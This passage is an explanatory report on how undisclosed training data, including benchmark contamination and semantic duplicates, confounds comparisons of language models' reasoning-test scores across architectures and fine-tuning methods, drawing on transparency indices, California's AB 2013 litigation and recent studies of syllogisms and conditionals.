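# Undisclosed training data and the comparison of reasoning in language models

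## How language models are trained and what developers disclose about the data

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It makes these predictions using a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, developers run the program on a large amount of text and adjust the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to improve later ones. What the finished model can do depends on its design, the training methods and, to a large extent, the text. Most developers do not disclose this text, so when one model scores higher than another on a test of logic or mathematics, people outside the companies have trouble working out why.

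### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model's only task is to predict the next token in a corpus that usually consists of web pages, with books, scientific papers and computer code mixed in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. That figure covers all of the model's training, since OpenAI does not break it down by stage. Outsiders can usually learn little more than the rough size of the training data and the broad kinds of material in it.

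Late in pre-training, many developers switch to a smaller, more carefully selected mixture of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions. This stage is called mid-training, though developers disagree about the name and about where the stage begins. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the change in text matters for reasoning tests because a worked solution to a logic problem closely resembles a test question with its answer attached. Outsiders tend to know least about this stage. The resulting model is still called a base model, so a base model may already have had considerable training in solving problems before anyone fine-tunes it.

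Fine-tuning covers all the training after that. In one form, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics, the grader can be a simple program that compares the final answer with the correct one. The data at this stage are prompts, model answers and collections of problems. Developers often describe the method in some detail but leave out the problems. In its GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI reports that it generated synthetic data with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and that specialized models may have produced examples for reasoning, among other purposes. It also had experienced professionals create data that resemble real knowledge work. OpenAI does not say how much of this material it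 used or at which stage.

### Closed, open-weight and open-data models

GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, which people can use through OpenAI's products but cannot download. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify, but it does not release the training text. OLMo is an open-data model from the American research institute AI2, which publishes both the parameters and the training text. This makes OLMo useful for controlled experiments.

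Someone can have all of a model's parameters and still not know what text it was trained on, partly because the parameters take up too little space to contain a copy. Ten trillion tokens of English come to roughly 40 terabytes of text, while a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 2 terabytes. Training also combines the effects of different passages. Each passage changes many parameters by tiny amounts, each parameter ends up as the sum of changes from an enormous number of passages, and nobody knows how to recover the passages from those sums. Models do retain some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times, and researchers use this to look for traces of particular texts. But a model may have been trained on a passage even if it fails to reproduce it.

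### Architectures and reasoning tests

A model's architecture is the layout of its computation, which the designers fix before training starts. Most current models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares the current token with every earlier token in the text and draws information from the relevant ones. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have a very large number of parameters without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

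A state-space model replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size. In the simplest version, the memory h after token number t follows from the memory one step earlier and the new input x:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), with output y(t) = C·h(t)

Here A, B and C are matrices that the model learns. Newer versions, such as Mamba, adjust the update to the current input. The computation needed to read a text grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas with full attention it grows with the square of the length. However, the model cannot look up a detail that its memory has dropped. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, combined attention layers, state-space layers and experts in its Jamba models.

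A logical-reasoning test asks whether a conclusion follows from given statements. A syllogism might state that all the violinists in an orchestra are vegetarians and that some vegetarians are left-handed. It does not follow that some of the violinists are left-handed, because the left-handed vegetarians may all be outside the orchestra. A conditional question might state that the red light blinks if the alarm is on, and that the red light is blinking. It does not follow that the alarm is on, because something else could make the light blink. The right answer depends only on the form of the argument, so in principle a model can work it out without having seen the question in training. A model trained on the question, or on hundreds like it, can give the same answer, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

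### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about their flagship models. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, and language models are the best-known kind. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The lowest score was 14, shared by xAI, which develops Grok, and the image-generation company Midjourney.

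The drop from 58 to 40 overstates how much less companies disclose. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, but the third, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), added new ones and made several others stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14; without them, the average is about 49. But some of the decline does come from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and only 30% of the companies that the index team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

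Training data is still one of the topics companies disclose least about. Releasing a model's weights does little to change this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 overall, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which Wan and colleagues also count as open developers, averaged 81. Outsiders may not know a model's architecture either. According to Stanford CRFM, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

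The most useful disclosure for interpreting a test score would be train-test overlap, the extent to which the test's own questions or answers appear in the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the papers, technical reports and websites for 30 developers' flagship models, covering results released before September 2024. It found adequate information about overlap for nine of the 30. Four of these (OLMo, Pythia, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) had open training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. The developers of the other five, which included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, had published an analysis of overlap or described how they filtered out test data before training. The developers of the remaining 21 models reported scores on public tests without adequate information about overlap.

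Even a pass meant fairly little, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of the methods, which they describe as inconsistent, opaque and often incomplete. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they assessed adequately disclosed overlap. These included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had all passed the earlier survey with older models. A stricter standard may explain part of the difference.

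### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information about their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI must post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any system they offer to Californians, including systems released as far back as 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics a summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training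 Data Transparency Act*).

It is unclear how detailed the summary must be. An earlier version of the bill called for a description of each dataset. According to an article from the law firm ECJ, legislators softened this requirement partly because a detailed account might let competitors infer which data a developer had used. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute sets no level of detail and that, as of January, the state's attorney general had issued no guidance. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs and names no datasets.

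The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, which developers give on a form with set headings. OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra includes the name of the company's web crawler, the approximate period of crawling (March 2013 to May 2026) and the date of the newest training data (August 6, 2026). But Common Crawl is the only dataset that OpenAI names. The form has a space for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, such as technical repositories, legal and government resources, and "community and general-interest sites".

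Suppose the syllogism about the violinists appeared in a public test in 2024, and a researcher wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra trained on it. The researcher may well find the question in Common Crawl, but this would not show that the model trained on it, because OpenAI filtered and deduplicated its public datasets before training, and outsiders do not know which pages survived. Even if the question is not in Common Crawl, it could have come in through OpenAI's own crawler, a private dataset or a vendor's problem set, or another model could have generated a close paraphrase of it as synthetic data. To check, the researcher would need the training text or a way to search it, which neither law requires developers to provide.

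Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures vague and argues that even a full account of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer chose them. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but even without the developer's reasons, a full account of the contents would help a great deal in interpreting test scores.

### The xAI case and the reasons for secrecy

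Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over the state's modest disclosure requirement, AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal declined in early March 2026 to block the law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At arguments on November 18, one of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The ruling will address only whether to block the law while the case proceeds, and the constitutional claims are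 still undecided.

Two AI policy organizations and a group of researchers have urged a US appeals court to uphold California's AI transparency law. In a brief, they told the court that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which can make test scores unreliable (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026).

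xAI's side of the argument deserves a hearing too. Developers spend a lot of time and money on finding good data, and a rival who learned where the data came from could skip much of the search. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI has also told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. Sokhansanj is doubtful that this defeats AB 2013, since OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. Yet those summaries were easy to post largely because they are so general. A disclosure detailed enough to help someone compare two models would come much closer to what xAI says it fears. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay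 in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may face different pressures from a company whose product is a consumer chatbot.

Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data, because potential plaintiffs could search a published corpus for evidence. Anthropic settled one lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok over allegedly pirated books. OpenAI is defending a suit by The New York Times. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that a representative of the company told California legislators that they should not require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. Much of the text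 in a corpus also belongs to other people, so a developer might have no right to publish it.

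## Why a difference in scores cannot be credited to architecture or fine-tuning

Two published models with different architectures almost always differ in their training text too, and usually in size, computation and fine-tuning. All these differences contribute to the gap between their scores. Researchers raised this problem when language models were much smaller and many developers still reported how much text they had used.

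*On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) lists the test scores of the leading models of the time alongside their size, training text and computation. Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT were both transformers of nearly the same size (110 million and 117 million parameters), but BERT predicted a missing word from the words on both sides of it, whereas GPT used only the words before it. BERT scored 5.5 points higher on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, and 6 points higher on RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese school pupils. BERT had also trained on at least twice as much text, and its training may have used more than twice as much computation, so the scores don't show how much the two-sided design helped.

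The developers of another model, XLNet, partly separated these causes. The large XLNet beat the large BERT, which had the same number of parameters, by almost 10 points on RACE, but it had trained on nearly ten times as much text. When a small XLNet was trained on the same text as the small BERT, it led by only about 1 point on RACE, but by 5 points on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. So the new design did help, but how much depended on the test, and it probably explained much less than the full gap between the large models on RACE.

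Aßenmacher and Heumann objected to statements of the form "architecture A is superior to architecture B on task X". They wanted such statements to specify the size, quality and subject matter of the corpus and the length of training. They also asked why the field had standard tests but no standard corpus for pre-training. Even BERT's training text could not serve as one, because part of it came from a collection of books that was no longer available for download.

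### The bias from leaving out the data

A simple equation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model's score S on a reasoning test is

S = a + b·A + c·D + e

Here A is 1 for a mixture-of-experts model and 0 for a dense one, and D is the percentage of the pre-training corpus that consists of reasoning text, such as worked solutions. The constant a is the score of a dense model trained on no such text, b is how much a mixture-of-experts architecture adds to the score, and c is how much each percent of reasoning text adds. The term e covers everything else, and for simplicity we assume it is unrelated to A.

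Outsiders can see S and often A, but not D. If they fit a straight line to S and A alone, the slope they get is Cov(A,S)/Var(A), the covariance of architecture and score divided by the variance of architecture. Substituting the equation for S gives

Cov(A,S)/Var(A) = b + c·Cov(A,D)/Var(A)

The extra term, c·Cov(A,D)/Var(A), is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if reasoning text has no effect on the score (c = 0) or if the average amount of it is the same for both architectures. Because A is either 0 or 1, the ratio Cov(A,D)/Var(A) equals the average D of the mixture-of-experts models minus the average D of the dense ones.

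Suppose a dense model trained on no reasoning text scores 40, a mixture-of-experts architecture adds 2 points, and each percentage point of reasoning text in the training data adds 3. Dense models trained on 1% reasoning text then score 40 + 3 = 43, and mixture-of-experts models trained on 5% score 40 + 2 + 15 = 57. If we attributed the whole 14-point gap to architecture, we would overestimate its effect by the 12 points that come from the difference in training data.

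No one could detect the mistake from the scores. If a were 43, the architecture added 14 points and the data added nothing, the dense models would still score 43 and the mixture-of-experts models 57. The scores would be the same if the architecture did nothing and each percent of text added 3.5 points, or if the architecture lowered scores by 6 points and each percent added 5. Any values of b and c for which b + 4c = 14 fit these scores, provided a adjusts to match. Testing a hundred more models of the same two kinds would only give a more precise estimate of the 14-point difference.

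Publishing D would help, but it would not be enough in this example. If every mixture-of-experts model had 5% reasoning text and every dense model had 1%, researchers still could not separate the effect of architecture from the effect of data. They would also need a model that combines the two differently, such as a dense model with 5% reasoning text. That model would score 55 if the architecture is worth 2 points, and 43 if the architecture is worth 14 points and the data has no effect.

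In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of causal inference. They define the effect of a change in training as the expected result with the change minus the expected result without it, with the rest of the training recipe held fixed. For a released mixture-of-experts model, that means comparing it with an otherwise identical dense model trained on the same text, which usually does not exist. Anyone who compares released models instead has to assume exchangeability, which means that models with the architecture do not differ systematically from models without it in other ways that matter. König and colleagues point out that no amount of data from released models can test this assumption, and that researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they can observe it.

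The assumption is probably false, because training text has changed along with architectures. Developers increasingly select text that resembles the tasks in popular tests, so a newer architecture tends to come with more test-like data. Comparing only models from the same year would remove some of this confounding, but two developers can have very different corpora even in the same month. König and colleagues also describe a selection effect in which some developers privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score, which makes their design choices look better than they are.

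The equation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an architecture adds the same number of points whatever the data. König and colleagues cite experiments in which the best choice of data changed when other training settings changed. If architecture and data interact in this way, there may be no single number of points that an architecture adds.

Researchers sometimes cannot determine whether training data explains a difference between models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini yielded usable text in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, more efficiently than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspected that Google's corpus contained proportionally less of both languages, which could explain the gap without any difference in architecture. They called this hypothesis untestable because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much text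 it has in each language.

The same argument applies to fine-tuning. Let A be 1 for models that have had a certain kind of reinforcement learning and 0 for the others. D then covers everything the base models learned beforehand, as well as the problems used in fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) says a gain after reinforcement learning could come from pre-training, the reinforcement learning, chance variation in training or the architecture, with no clear way to tell them apart. A detailed account of the fine-tuning does not solve this, because some effects of the pre-training data persist through fine-tuning, as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes. One remedy is to hold the base model fixed and vary only the fine-tuning. For architecture, the remedy is to compare models trained on the same data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) did this with 64 models, trained from scratch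 and tested before any fine-tuning.

### Why many models may amount to few observations

Comparing dozens of models instead of two reduces the error due to chance, but by less than it would if the models were independent, because models in one family share much of their data and design. Suppose a researcher compares ten fine-tuned versions of one dense base model with ten versions of one mixture-of-experts base model. The 20 scores come from only two pre-training corpora, and any difference between the corpora affects all 20.

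*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) traced the ancestry of 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. Developers had trained only six of them from scratch, and the rest were fine-tuned from those six, so the 21 models amount to a sample of six for a question about pre-training.

The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect gives a way to calculate the loss:

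design effect = 1 + ρ·(n − 1)

In this formula, n is the average number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between the scores of models in the same family. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative. With 25 models in five families of five and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the 25 models are as informative as about seven independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would be as informative as five.

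Treating related results as independent leads to false positives. According to *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models' answers, the usual corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups to work well. With panels of 11 to 20 models, a significance test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time, even when each model counts as a separate group. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few independent groups describe the models they tested and not generalize to others.

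*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured the overlap among 17 models that answer questions about images by correlating, for every pair, the records of which questions each model got right. The average correlation was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By the paper's calculation, the 17 models carried as much information as fewer than three independent ones. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for comparisons of average scores, because some questions are hard for every model, which raises the correlation even between models that have no training in common. The difference between 0.67 and 0.53 is better evidence of what families share.

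### A study of syllogisms

Two 2026 studies draw conclusions about architecture and training from reasoning tests on published models. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow traditional or modern logic. For example, the argument "all dragons are reptiles, and all reptiles are cold-blooded, so some dragons are cold-blooded" is valid in traditional logic but not in modern logic.

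In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all dragons are reptiles" implies that there are dragons. This implication, called existential import, makes the argument valid. In modern logic the sentence means only that anything that is a dragon is a reptile, or ∀x (Dx → Rx), which is true even if there are no dragons. But "some dragons are cold-blooded", or ∃x (Dx ∧ Cx), requires at least one dragon. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism, and modern logic rejects the nine that depend on existential import.

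Zang and colleagues generated 200 sets of three terms. In half of them, the subject of the conclusion was something that does not exist. They put every set into all 24 forms, in English and Chinese, which made 9,600 questions. They then scored each model's answers twice, once under each system of logic.

Every argument in this test is valid in traditional logic, so a model's traditional score is the percentage of arguments it calls "valid". A model that always answers "valid" scores 100% on traditional logic and 62.5% (15/24) on modern logic. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored almost exactly that. Because the test contains no argument that both systems reject, a high traditional score could come from a model that applies traditional logic or from one that answers "valid" to everything. A model that applies modern logic perfectly scores 62.5% on traditional logic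 and 100% on modern logic, as GPT-5 did in both languages.

The table gives some of the scores for English questions about things that exist. In thinking mode, a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. "A3B" in a model's name means the model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Architecture | Mode | Traditional score (%) | Modern score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
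| Qwen3-8B | Dense | Non-thinking | 85.5 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | Thinking | 64.8 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | Non-thinking | 91.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | Thinking | 78.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | Non-thinking | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | Thinking | 67.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Dense | Non-thinking | 96.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dense | Non-thinking | 99.1 | 63.0 |
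| GPT-5 | Not published | Not specified | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The best-supported conclusion is that thinking moves a model towards modern logic, because this comparison keeps the base model the same. Qwen3-8B rejected 94% of the arguments in the nine disputed forms with thinking on, up from 29% with it off. Telling the model to think step by step in its non-thinking mode raised its modern score by only 3 points, to 72.6%.

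Zang and colleagues credit the change to reinforcement learning. But users switch between the two modes of Qwen3-8B without changing its weights, so both modes have had the same reinforcement learning. The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning at length before answering, in a model trained to do so. Qwen3-8B also had the largest gain among the dense Qwen models, compared with 14 points for the 32B model and 17 for the 4B. These scores also depend on the prompt, which first asks whether the terms are empty sets and so hints at the modern reading. Without that hint, Qwen3-8B scored 87.1% in thinking mode.

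Zang and colleagues conclude that Qwen models shift to modern logic as they grow, while Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models stay with traditional logic. But the three families' base models were trained on different, largely undisclosed text. The study also includes thinking modes and mixture-of-experts models for Qwen but not for Llama or Gemma. Most of the contrast disappears when Llama and Gemma are compared with a dense Qwen model in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-32B scored 70.5% on modern logic in that mode, the similarly sized Gemma-3-27B scored 65.7%, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 63.0%. All three scores are fairly close to the 62.5% that a model gets by always answering "valid".

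In non-thinking mode, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 98.5% on modern logic, while the dense Qwen3-32B scored 70.5%. The two models come from the same developer and have almost the same total number of parameters, so the 28-point gap looks like strong evidence about architecture. Zang and colleagues cautiously describe a correlation and suggest that mixture-of-experts designs make it easier to train higher-capacity models.

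The two models probably had different fine-tuning, however. Zang and colleagues list the mixture-of-experts model as "Instruct" but give no version number. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, used that label for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an updated version of the original model's non-thinking mode. Alibaba Cloud advertises major improvements in general capabilities over the earlier release on its *qwen3-30b-a3b-instruct-2507* page. Qwen specifically lists better logical reasoning for the corresponding update of the larger 235B model. If the study used these versions, as the names suggest, it compared an updated mixture-of-experts model with a dense model from the original release.

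Other results in the study are also evidence against architecture as the explanation. In thinking mode, the gap between the same two models shrinks from 28 points to less than 2. Before fine-tuning, the mixture-of-experts base model rejected only 3% of the arguments in the nine disputed forms in English, while the much smaller dense Qwen3-8B base model rejected 43%. This is not conclusive, because there is no result for a dense Qwen base model of similar size. But it suggests that the 98.5% result is due more to fine-tuning than to the mixture-of-experts design.

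All the mixture-of-experts models in the main comparison are from the Qwen family, so the finding depends on one developer's choices. In a separate test of diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, the mixture-of-experts model SDAR-30B-A3B answered "valid" 99.7% of the time.

Zang and colleagues report that Qwen and Llama models generally did better in Chinese and Gemma models in English, and they attribute this to patterns in the training data. A model's architecture is the same in both languages, so a gap between them within one model plausibly comes from uneven training text. But Gemma and the other families also have different base models, and testing the explanation would require knowing how much Chinese and English reasoning text each developer used.

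### A study of conditionals

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) found no effect of architecture. They gave 25 models and 313 people questions about "if" sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Some sentences were ordinary conditionals, such as a promise that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn. Others were what linguists call biscuit conditionals, such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John wants it.

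In the critical questions, Paul had not mowed the lawn or John was not hungry, so the condition was false. Strict logic doesn't determine whether Paul got the money or whether there is pizza. The researchers marked an answer as correct if it matched the usual human reading, which is that Paul did not get the money and that there is pizza. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for ordinary conditionals and 57% for biscuit conditionals.

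A model that sticks to strict logic therefore loses marks on these questions. GPT-5 got every syllogism right but was among the weaker models here. Llama-3.3-70B was the most accurate overall because it treated nearly every "if" as "if and only if". That gave it 97% on the critical ordinary conditionals but 17% on the biscuit conditionals.

Morosi and colleagues then grouped the models by architecture, openness and training type. Dense models averaged 63.6% and mixture-of-experts models 66.4% (p = 0.70). Open models averaged 62.6% and closed ones 66.8% (p = 0.58). Models for general text generation averaged 63.8%, reasoning models 64.8% and hybrids of the two 65.3% (p = 0.996). No difference was statistically significant, and they concluded that a model's accuracy is "neither predicted nor boosted" by its openness, training type or architecture.

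Some of the architecture labels look doubtful. Morosi and colleagues write that developers of proprietary models restrict access to their architecture, yet they classify GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and three Claude models as dense. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the architectures of these models, and OpenAI earned no points for information about its model in the transparency index described earlier. The dense group contains 17 models, including these six. If all six were typical mixture-of-experts models, the measured gap between the groups would be only 11/17, or about 65%, of the real one. Some of the labels for training type also look doubtful, since the researchers class GPT-4o as generative but its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, as a reasoning model.

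The sample is also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Suppose the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 17 models in one group and eight in the other, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points. The observed gap of 2.8 points would then be compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for mixture-of-experts models to a 15-point advantage.

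Leaving out a single model can reverse the result. DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned to pick out the passage of a text that answers a question, scored zero, probably because it could not answer this kind of question. Without it, the average for dense models rises from 63.6% to 67.6%, above the average for mixture-of-experts models, and the average for open models rises from 62.6% to 67.4%, above the average for closed ones.

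Even with a large sample and correct labels, the null result could still be wrong, because omitted-variable bias can hide an effect as well as create one. Suppose a mixture-of-experts architecture adds 6 points and each percentage point of helpful text in the training data adds 3. If the mixture-of-experts models had 2 percentage points less helpful text than the others, the measured gap would be 6 − 6 = 0, and a researcher might conclude that architecture does not matter.

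In this test, even guessing which group the bias favours is hard. The dense group includes some old and small models, such as DistilBERT and Falcon-7B, while most of the mixture-of-experts models are large and recent, which should favour the mixture-of-experts group. But a newer model may have trained on more formal logic, which could lead it to apply strict logic and lose marks on the critical questions.

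Morosi and colleagues acknowledge that their unbalanced sample limits causal conclusions, and they attribute the differences between models partly to "largely opaque" combinations of training data and fine-tuning. Their results support the claim that these labels did not predict accuracy among the 25 models. But while the training data remain undisclosed, equal averages cannot show whether an architecture causes higher accuracy.

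## How training data raise scores on reasoning tests

The bias from hidden data depends on how strongly the data affect scores. The worked example above assumed that each percentage point of reasoning text adds 3 points to the score. Researchers can measure the actual effect in models whose training text they know, either because the developer published it or because they trained the models themselves. In some of these experiments the model has memorized the test's answers, in others it has learned a method that works on new questions, and many cases fall in between.

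### Test-item contamination

The simplest way for training data to raise a score is to include the test's own questions and answers. Many tests are public, and web crawlers collect copies of them from code repositories, papers and forums. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) classifies contamination by what happens to the test items before they enter the corpus. A corpus may contain the whole test word for word, only some of its items, or items scattered among unrelated documents.

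Individual items can change too. A "masked" copy of the syllogism about the violinists might include the answer but omit the premises. A "noised" copy might reword the question, and an "augmented" copy might add a list of wrong answers. Palavalli and colleagues do not count questions that appear without their answers as contamination, but some other researchers do.

To measure the effect, researchers insert test items into a corpus a known number of times, train a model on it and compare the model's accuracy on those items with its accuracy on items they left out. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did this with seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of the left-out questions, 65% of those inserted four times, 81% of those inserted 12 times and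 96% of those inserted 144 times. One copy of 10,000 questions took up about 0.003% of the corpus.

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and most current models train on far more. Further training on other text makes a model forget the test items. When Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies of a question no longer had a measurable effect. They also gave a partly trained OLMo-7B four copies of several tests, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later retrained OLMo-2-1B with inserted items and found a gain of about 1 point from four copies and 19 points from 144.

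A few copies of a test early in pre-training may do little to the final score, because the model can forget them during later training. Copies in mid-training or fine-tuning are more worrying because little training follows. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different fine-tuning data. A version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six reasoning tests. Another, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of all six tests, averaged 53.3%. On one of the tests, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, the first version scored 21.7% and the second 40%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no copies of the tests, averaged 61.2%.

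A model needs more copies of a test in its training data to memorize written solutions than to memorize which options are correct. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, to the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to an uncontaminated model, and with about 100 copies they scored close to the maximum. To get a problem right, a model had to reproduce a solution that could run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token could stop it from doing so. Choosing tokens more randomly cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

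When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero, no matter how many copies the model had seen. The gain came entirely from memorization, so it shouldn't count as reasoning. But these models were too small to solve competition problems without memorizing them. A larger model that can already follow a worked solution might learn something from it that helps with other problems. It might also need fewer than 100 copies, since the benefit of a given number of copies grew with model size.

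### Semantic duplicates

Developers usually remove test items from a corpus by searching for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A semantic duplicate gets past this filter because it expresses the meaning of a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a recent version of AI2's open-data model.

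Researchers searched a 1% sample of the base model's training data and all of the fine-tuning data. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For two programming tests, the researchers then used a language model to classify the 100 closest matches to each test item as duplicates or non-duplicates.

The results varied widely by test. All 257 tasks in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 77.5% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. They found a few semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, but the reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. The true rates are probably higher, since the search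 covered so little of the base model's data.

Many of the programming duplicates probably didn't come from the test. One MBPP task is to write a function that turns a nested list into a flat one, which programmers often do. The ZebraLogic copies are harder to excuse because Olmo 3's developers reported its ZebraLogic score. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase to training on the puzzles. This is plausible but not certain, since the same stage included other training data. The preceding fine-tuning stage had raised the score by about 10 points, and they found no duplicates in its data.

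To measure the effect directly, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each test and then scored it on both halves. For each test, they also scored the model on a related one they had not trained it on: True Detective for MuSR, ARC Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | Half used for training (%) | Other half (%) | Related test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
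| MuSR | None | 66.0 (whole test) | 66.0 (whole test) | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 (whole test) | 36.9 (whole test) | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
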